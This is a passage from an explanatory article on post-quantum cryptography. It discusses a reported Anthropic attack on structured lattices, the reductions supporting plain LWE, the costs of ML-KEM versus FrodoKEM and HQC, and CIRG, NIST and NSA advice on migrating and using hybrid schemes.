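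GapSVP gives information about the length of the shortest vector, but no vector. With exact lengths, you could search for one by discarding half of the lattice's points in a way that leaves a sparser lattice, then asking for the length again. If it hasn't changed, a shortest vector is still there, and you can repeat the step. With approximate lengths, you can't tell whether the vector survived or a longer one took its place. *Search-to-Decision Reductions for Lattice Problems with Approximation Factors (Slightly) Greater Than One* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) shows how to turn approximate answers into vectors, but only if the approximation factor γ doesn't exceed 1 by much more than (log n)/n. At dimension 500, ignoring constants, this means estimating lengths to within about 2%. Cryptographers typically need γ to be in the hundreds or more.

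Anthropic's paper on search SVP deals with both difficulties by reducing search SVP to SIVP, GapSVP and LWE. So someone who believes only that short vectors are hard to find, even for quantum computers, can now conclude that suitable versions of LWE are hard too. For the values of γ that matter in cryptography, it had been an open question whether finding a short vector is harder than estimating its length.

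The paper on SIVP and LWE concerns the dual attack, which cancels the secret as in the earlier SIS example modulo 17. If each error in that example is at most 1, the leftover combination of errors can be as large as 7, which is nearly half of 17 and so hard to tell from a random number. Modulo 3,329, a result of 7 or less would stand out. Anyone who can find short lattice vectors can therefore attack LWE if its errors are small enough compared with the modulus. Anthropic's theorem is the converse for quantum computers, that a method for solving LWE can be used to find short lattice vectors.

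This equivalence is only partly reassuring about LWE. An attacker cannot exploit a peculiarity of LWE without also solving a general lattice problem, but a fast quantum method for SIVP would break LWE. LWE is also easier to solve when the errors are small, so the theorem may not cover the versions that a cautious designer would choose.

The encryption scheme in the remaining paper needs GapSVP to be hard only for γ of about n. A smaller γ gives a stronger guarantee, because estimating a length precisely is harder than estimating it roughly. At dimension 500, ignoring logarithmic factors, γ is about 500 for this scheme and about $n^{1.5}$, or 11,000, for Regev's original cryptosystem.

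The proof is also classical, meaning it doesn't use quantum computers. Regev's proof turns any attack on the encryption, even one that runs on a laptop, into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. If quantum computers could solve those problems easily, Regev's proof would no longer rule out a laptop attack. A classical proof would still rule it out as long as the problems stayed hard for ordinary computers. Earlier classical proofs based on GapSVP itself needed a modulus of at least $2^{n/2}$, which has 76 digits at dimension 500.

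### How much a theorem can show

These theorems prove only that one problem is hard if another is, so they ultimately rest on an unproven assumption that some lattice problem is hard. The structured problems have theorems of this kind too. Those theorems remain correct after Anthropic's algorithm, but the assumption behind them now looks much less plausible for module lattices of large degree and fixed rank.

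Complexity theorists would like to replace the assumption with NP-hardness. If the lattice problem were NP-hard, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Liu notes in *On Basing Search SIVP on NP-Hardness* that exact SIVP is NP-hard, but that the version with γ of about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ probably isn't. Known encryption schemes need a larger γ, which makes the problem even easier. So even a proof that P differs from NP would probably not settle whether lattice-based encryption is secure.

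The theorems are also weak at practical sizes. Turning an LWE solver into a lattice algorithm adds running time and lengthens the vectors it finds. In small dimensions, the resulting algorithm may do no better than existing methods, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. Sarkar found in *Concrete analysis of approximate ideal-SIVP to decision ring-LWE reduction* that the loss in the main theorem for Ring-LWE is so large that the theorem gives no meaningful security guarantee.

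Plain LWE has the same trouble. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein points to a 2023 paper in which Joel Gärtner worked out a complete proof and tried to make the dimension as small as possible. By Bernstein's account, the dimension was still well above 10,000. The largest version of ML-KEM has dimension 1,024.

Anthropic's reassuring theorems about unstructured lattices are therefore asymptotic, as is its attack on structured ones. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the attack because it helps only at enormous sizes, yet treat the theorems as a guarantee for a scheme with a few hundred unknowns.

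The theorems are still useful at any size, because they connect LWE to an older problem. Researchers have been trying to find short vectors in general lattices since long before LWE existed. If breaking LWE would also produce short vectors, those decades of failure are evidence that LWE is hard too, at least against attacks that keep working as the dimension grows.

### How much a failed search can show

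A search for attacks doesn't depend on an unproven assumption, and it can test the exact sizes in use, but it covers only the ideas people have tried. Cryptographers have always relied heavily on this kind of evidence. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI call it best practice to trust systems that have survived repeated attempts to break them.

How much trust a failed search earns depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices exists. If Anthropic's models had an even chance of finding such an attack, their failure should lower your estimate to about 5%. If they had only a one-in-twenty chance, it should fall only to about 9.5%. (These numbers are invented.)

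The models found a new attack on structured lattices, which shows they were capable of original work in this area. Their failure on unstructured lattices is therefore more informative than failure by a system that had never found anything. But structured lattices offer more to exploit, and a model could be good at using algebraic patterns but weak on problems that lack them. Anthropic also has not published how much effort went into the unsuccessful searches. CIRG's phrase "meaningful evidence" seems about right, as long as readers don't take "meaningful" to mean "strong".

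The same searches found no better classical attack on the structured standards either, which gives those standards some support. The papers therefore give no reason to think that ML-KEM has become weaker against an attacker without a quantum computer.

### The argument over structure

Before he had seen the paper, Aaronson wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and he expected cryptographers to fall back on generic lattice problems. He had been uneasy about structured lattices for years. When NIST chose its schemes in 2022, he asked people "why dance on the ledge?" when they could accept larger keys in exchange for a problem less likely to have a clever algorithm, but he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

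Aaronson's later caveat about the rank, which Tsai quotes, considerably weakens the original verdict, since Module-LWE includes problems of high rank. But his question about the ledge doesn't depend on the verdict. Designers added structure that an attacker might one day exploit, and one now has, though only at sizes that nobody uses.

Bernstein had already made a more detailed case against structure in June 2026. He started with ideal lattices, which Craig Gentry used in his 2009 system for fully homomorphic encryption. With the usual power-of-two ring, a quantum computer can break that system in polynomial time. In a 2012 paper, the inventors of Ring-LWE claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for it, but these depend on ideal lattices, which Bernstein thinks experts have given up on. He concludes only that ideal lattices are a poor argument for Ring-LWE's strength, not that Ring-LWE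 is weak.

NewHope, the direct predecessor of Kyber, used single polynomials (rank one). Kyber's designers moved to higher rank, and their 2017 documentation cites the progress of attacks on rank one and describes higher rank as having "somewhat reduced structure". Bernstein noted that these attacks had already overcome other supposed barriers, and asked whether the barrier between rank one and higher rank would be next. Anthropic's theorem shows that his worry was well founded in theory, because it overcomes that barrier when the rank is fixed and the degree grows. It does not do so at the sizes used in ML-KEM.

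Defenders of the standards rely on what attackers can do at those sizes. In the passage Bernstein was answering, a supporter of ML-KEM wrote that no known attack beats generic lattice reduction by exploiting the structure at rank two or above with the standard's parameters. Kyber's designers had made the same judgment and analysed its Module-LWE problem as if it were plain LWE. Ryan still says the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure.

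Bernstein calls the supporter's claim false, citing *On the concrete hardness gap between MLWE and LWE*, a February 2026 paper that claims to save a few bits by using the structure of ML-KEM's modules. Espitau and colleagues concluded a month later that no structured attack did better than the generic ones. The disagreement matters little, because each bit saved halves the attacker's work, so saving three bits would reduce $2^{140}$ operations to $2^{137}$, which is still far too many to carry out.

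His better objection is to the word "known". You can't tell from a list of known attacks how likely the next one is, which matters to people who want messages to stay secret for decades. The defenders' claim still held after November, but only because it included the words "at these parameters"; without them, Anthropic's algorithm would be a counterexample. According to 每日天使's paraphrase, Chris Peikert finds the gap between the asymptotic picture and the concrete one unsettling, and largely new territory for cryptography.

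### What it costs to drop the structure

Defenders also point out that the structure makes schemes more efficient. Comparing ML-KEM-512 with FrodoKEM-640 shows how much, since both aim at the same security level. FrodoKEM-640 is the smallest version of FrodoKEM, the best-known encryption scheme that uses plain LWE.

| | ML-KEM-512 | FrodoKEM-640 |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers in the array | 1,024 | 409,600 |
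| Answers in the public key | 512 | 5,120 |
| Bits per answer | 12 | 15 |
| Seed for the array | 32 bytes | 16 bytes |
| Public key | 800 bytes | 9,616 bytes |
| Ciphertext | 768 bytes | about 9,700 bytes |

The public-key sizes follow from the rows above them. In ML-KEM-512, 512 answers of 12 bits take up 768 bytes, and the seed brings the total to 800 bytes. In FrodoKEM-640, 5,120 answers of 15 bits take up 9,600 bytes, and the seed brings the total to 9,616 bytes, about twelve times the size of the ML-KEM-512 key.

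FrodoKEM-640 has so many answers because it uses eight secrets of 640 numbers each. When the answers are polynomials, each one has 256 coefficients and can carry a 256-bit message, one bit per coefficient. A plain number can't hold a whole message, so FrodoKEM-640 spreads 128 bits over an 8-by-8 grid of numbers, two bits in each. The seed saves even more space than in ML-KEM, since the full array would take up 768,000 bytes, but both computers still have to generate the whole array and multiply by it.

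A public key and a ciphertext together take up 1,568 bytes in ML-KEM-512 and a little over 19,000 in FrodoKEM-640. An ML-KEM-512 key fits into one ordinary internet packet of about 1,500 bytes, while a FrodoKEM-640 key needs seven. The larger size is a serious drawback for a server that handles thousands of new connections a second, or for a small device with a slow radio link. But an extra 18 kilobytes hardly matters to someone sending a file that has to stay secret for thirty years, and in that case Aaronson's question is hard to answer.

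Larger keys don't remove the other risks of lattices. Bernstein points out that FrodoKEM descends from a 2010 design whose designers estimated that breaking it in dimension 256 would take about $2^{150}$ operations. Many small improvements in generic attacks made that estimate far too high, which is why FrodoKEM uses much larger dimensions. Two papers, in October and December 2025, each claimed to improve attacks by a few more bits. Bernstein also showed that if people sent $2^{40}$ ciphertexts, about a trillion, to one public key of the original FrodoKEM-640, a large-scale attack that is feasible today could decrypt one of them. FrodoKEM's designers renamed that version "ephemeral FrodoKEM" and issued a revised one. None of these attacks needed algebraic structure.

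## Could the attack become practical, and what do reviewers advise?

Many small improvements have made attacks on plain LWE much faster since 2010. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to Anthropic's attack too, "in the near future". It leaves open what it calls a key question, whether a better version will threaten ML-KEM or ML-DSA, and gives no probability. Ryan is similarly cautious, answering "Not yet" to the question of whether the result breaks the standards.

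Even an enormous improvement to the attack could make no difference to anyone who uses the standards. A trillion is about $2^{40}$, so making the attack a trillion times faster would lower the exponent in its running time by only 40, and that exponent is well over 1,000. Researchers would need more than twenty successive speed-ups of that size just to match the older attacks on ML-KEM-512, which are themselves far from practical.

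A change in how the running time grows could do much more, because it would shrink the exponent itself. Aaronson's update emphasized the rank so strongly for this reason. The present theorem doesn't show whether such a change is possible, so the size of the gap is good evidence about the current attack but weaker evidence about its successors.

Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, told Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, that newly discovered flaws have eliminated at least one algorithm in every round of NIST's competition so far. That is a high failure rate, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA came through the same rounds. AI models may speed up the search for attacks, which would make the past rate a poor guide to how often new attacks will succeed.

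### CIRG's advice

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because delay would mean relying for longer on RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. Even if someone made the lattice attack practical, it would still need a large quantum computer, and the owner of that computer could almost certainly use Shor's algorithm to break the older systems too.

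CIRG advises those adopting the current standards to use the highest security level that each application can support. The statement doesn't explain why, but a higher level makes the older attacks much slower, and its higher rank also slows Anthropic's attack.

Using ML-KEM-1024 instead of the default, ML-KEM-768, adds little overhead for most uses. A public key and a ciphertext together take up 3,136 bytes, compared with 2,272. But the larger key no longer fits into one ordinary internet packet, and some small devices have little memory to spare. The National Security Agency (NSA) had already chosen the highest security level, specifying ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 for national security systems, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

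CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. In a hybrid key exchange, two computers run two key-agreement schemes, such as ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve scheme, and combine the resulting secrets into one encryption key. An eavesdropper has to break both schemes to find that key, so a flaw in only one doesn't expose the messages.

A 2019 experiment by Google and Cloudflare shows why it is worth combining a post-quantum scheme with an established one. Some of its connections used both an elliptic-curve scheme and SIKE, a then-promising post-quantum candidate. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Anyone who had recorded those connections would still have had to break the elliptic-curve scheme to read them.

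Today, ML-KEM is usually paired with an elliptic-curve scheme. That pairing protects well against an attack on ML-KEM by ordinary computers, but offers little protection against a better version of Anthropic's algorithm, since an attacker with the necessary quantum computer could also break the elliptic curve. To survive a quantum attack on module lattices, a hybrid needs a second scheme that is also post-quantum but works differently.

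Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST has confirmed a way for hybrid key exchange to pass FIPS 140, the US government's validation process for cryptographic products. Johnson reports that Google has urged website operators to adopt hybrid ML-KEM.

CIRG also advises designing systems so that their operators can replace a scheme quickly. Engineers call this crypto agility, which NIST defines as the ability to replace and adapt algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. Replacing a scheme is easier for a browser maker, which can send out a new one in an ordinary update, than for the maker of an industrial controller, which may have fixed the scheme in hardware that will stay in service for twenty years.

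Cryptographic agility, the ability to switch algorithms quickly, helps signatures more than encryption. If someone broke ML-DSA, operators could switch to another signature scheme and stop accepting the old signatures. If someone broke ML-KEM, a switch would protect new messages but not those an eavesdropper had already recorded. Messages that must stay secret for decades therefore need a hybrid scheme from the start.

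### HQC and the shortage of alternatives

Replacing a scheme quickly requires an alternative. CIRG "strongly" recommends that NIST and other bodies give priority to standardizing more public-key systems based on diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. It doesn't use "strongly" for any of its other recommendations. The unstructured lattices that Anthropic's other papers support are one possibility, though systems based on them would still depend on lattices.

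ML-KEM is the only key-exchange standard that NIST has finished. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC (Hamming Quasi-Cyclic) as a backup because it uses different mathematics. Like an ML-KEM public key, an HQC public key contains a noisy equation between polynomials, but each coefficient is a single bit, and an error is small if it changes few of them. The recipient removes the errors with an error-correcting code, the technique that lets a scratched disc play properly.

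HQC sends roughly 6,700 bytes per exchange at its lowest security level, about four times as much as ML-KEM-512 and a third as much as FrodoKEM-640. Like ML-KEM, it uses algebraic structure to keep its keys fairly small. The "quasi-cyclic" in its name refers to a pattern in which shifting one row of numbers produces the next. Users who switched to HQC would therefore no longer depend on lattices, but they would still depend on algebraic structure. Anthropic's theorem is about lattices and doesn't cover HQC.

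HQC is also late. NIST expected a draft standard within about a year of choosing it, but Bureaucracy Times found that NIST's transition report of October 2026 still listed it as under development. According to the report, NIST has no current plans for any other backup for key exchange. CIRG, in calling for more designs, is in effect asking NIST to change its plans. The case for changing them seems strong, because a standard takes years to write and people may need the alternative at short notice.

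Signatures are in a better position because NIST approved SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions, in August 2024, the same day as ML-DSA. SLH-DSA signatures are larger, at 7,856 to 49,856 bytes compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA. The extra size matters little for a software update of several hundred megabytes, but a great deal for a web connection, which usually involves several signatures.

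The NSA has taken a narrower approach. Bureaucracy Times quotes the agency's guidance that SLH-DSA is "not approved for any use" in national security systems, although the NSA allows other hash-based schemes for signing software and firmware. In a December 2024 edition of the guidance, the NSA wrote that it didn't plan to add NIST's future post-quantum standards. That was before NIST chose HQC, and the NSA may yet revise its position. If it doesn't, the most sensitive American systems will depend on module lattices for all their key exchange, the kind of concentration CIRG wants to avoid.

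### What should existing users do?

Ryan advises people who already use the lattice standards to "do nothing" for now, because keeping the same keys and algorithms adds no risk of quantum attack, while rushing to replace them could cause a mistake that exposes data immediately. In the longer term, users should prepare to change their key size or algorithm if standards bodies withdraw the current ones.

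This is largely consistent with CIRG's recommendation about security levels, which is for people who are adopting the standards and can easily choose a larger version. An organization that already runs ML-KEM-768 would have to reconfigure working systems to guard against an attack that doesn't yet exist.

Ryan told those still planning to adopt the standards to watch for guidance, and noted on 1 December that NIST had not yet commented. Two days later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It urged organizations to speed up the transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

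NIST is defending its own standards, so its confidence is weaker evidence than an outside reviewer's. But CIRG, whose members don't answer to NIST, reached the same conclusion about the versions in use. Neither group promises that the standards will stay secure indefinitely.

NIST plans to change its timetable for replacing the older algorithms. Its October report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), set out how products should move to the new ones. According to Ivezic, the report says NIST will deprecate, or discourage the use of, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030. NIST now says that advances in AI make it urgent to reconsider how long the older algorithms will remain adequate, and Johnson reports that it is preparing a faster schedule.

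### The weaknesses announced on 5 December

The hurry is partly due to a separate discovery of weaknesses in today's cryptography, which Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics rather than the software, so they have been there all along. The companies say the flaws are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

The two announcements came five days apart and both involved unreleased AI models, so people easily confused them.

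| | Lattice papers | Weaknesses announced on 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | Problems on structured lattices, at very large sizes | Some cryptography in use today, which the companies have not named |
| Needs a quantum computer? | Yes | The companies have not said |
| Effect on ML-KEM and ML-DSA | No practical effect at present | None, according to the companies |
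| What outsiders can check | The papers and their formal proofs | No technical details are public |

The lack of detail has encouraged speculation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the discoveries break the affected systems or only weaken them. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince said that the company had received a briefing, and he told people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

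Google has announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme. According to Johnson, it gave no reason. Prince's advice and Google's decision both suggest that elliptic curves are involved, but neither confirms it, and Google could have other good reasons to retire an old scheme.

Outsiders also have to take the companies' word that the post-quantum standards are unaffected, though there is some indirect support for the claim. After the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, the NSA told the operators of its most sensitive networks to move to those standards. The agency would have little reason to do this if it knew of a flaw in them.

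### Why the NSA is asking for a faster move

On 2 December, the NSA urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which in practice means ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic had published its attack on the mathematics of both schemes two days earlier, so the call looked like either a response to the lattice papers or a failure to take them seriously.

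Early reports, such as Otto's (2026) *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treated the NSA's push as a response to Anthropic's disclosures about the two standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, thought the connection was unclear, noting that the NSA spoke of discoveries by "companies" in the plural and that its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. Their doubt was justified, since Anthropic and OpenAI have now said that the government was referring to the undisclosed weaknesses.

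The call would make sense even without those weaknesses. The lattice papers make ML-KEM and ML-DSA look somewhat less secure in the long run, but both are still far harder for a quantum computer to break than the systems they replace.

The NSA says, in the release that Tsai quotes, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, so each month of delay adds to what they could eventually read. An organization that waited for cryptographers to settle whether structured lattices are secure would leave its traffic exposed to an attack that people already know how to carry out with a powerful enough quantum computer, in order to avoid one that may never work.

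According to Otto, new acquisitions for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA's warning that equipment bought without this protection could need "costly hardware replacement". In its guidance, the NSA suggests larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

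Reports differ on the deadline for the rest of the federal government. Otto says an executive order moved it from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin say agencies still have until 2035 to finish, but must convert their most important systems by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for signatures. Their account fits better with that of Moody and colleagues, who say the order and a related memorandum direct agencies to prioritize their most sensitive systems.

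Other officials and companies favour moving sooner. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish converting their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most others, according to Otto.

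The lattice papers have made moving quickly riskier. Because HQC isn't ready, organizations that hurry will install equipment that relies on module lattices for post-quantum key exchange. If that equipment has too little memory for HQC's larger messages, its owners may have to replace it to change schemes. Bureaucracy Times notes that the NSA partly addresses this in its release by telling owners to build in cryptographic agility and enough memory to support it.
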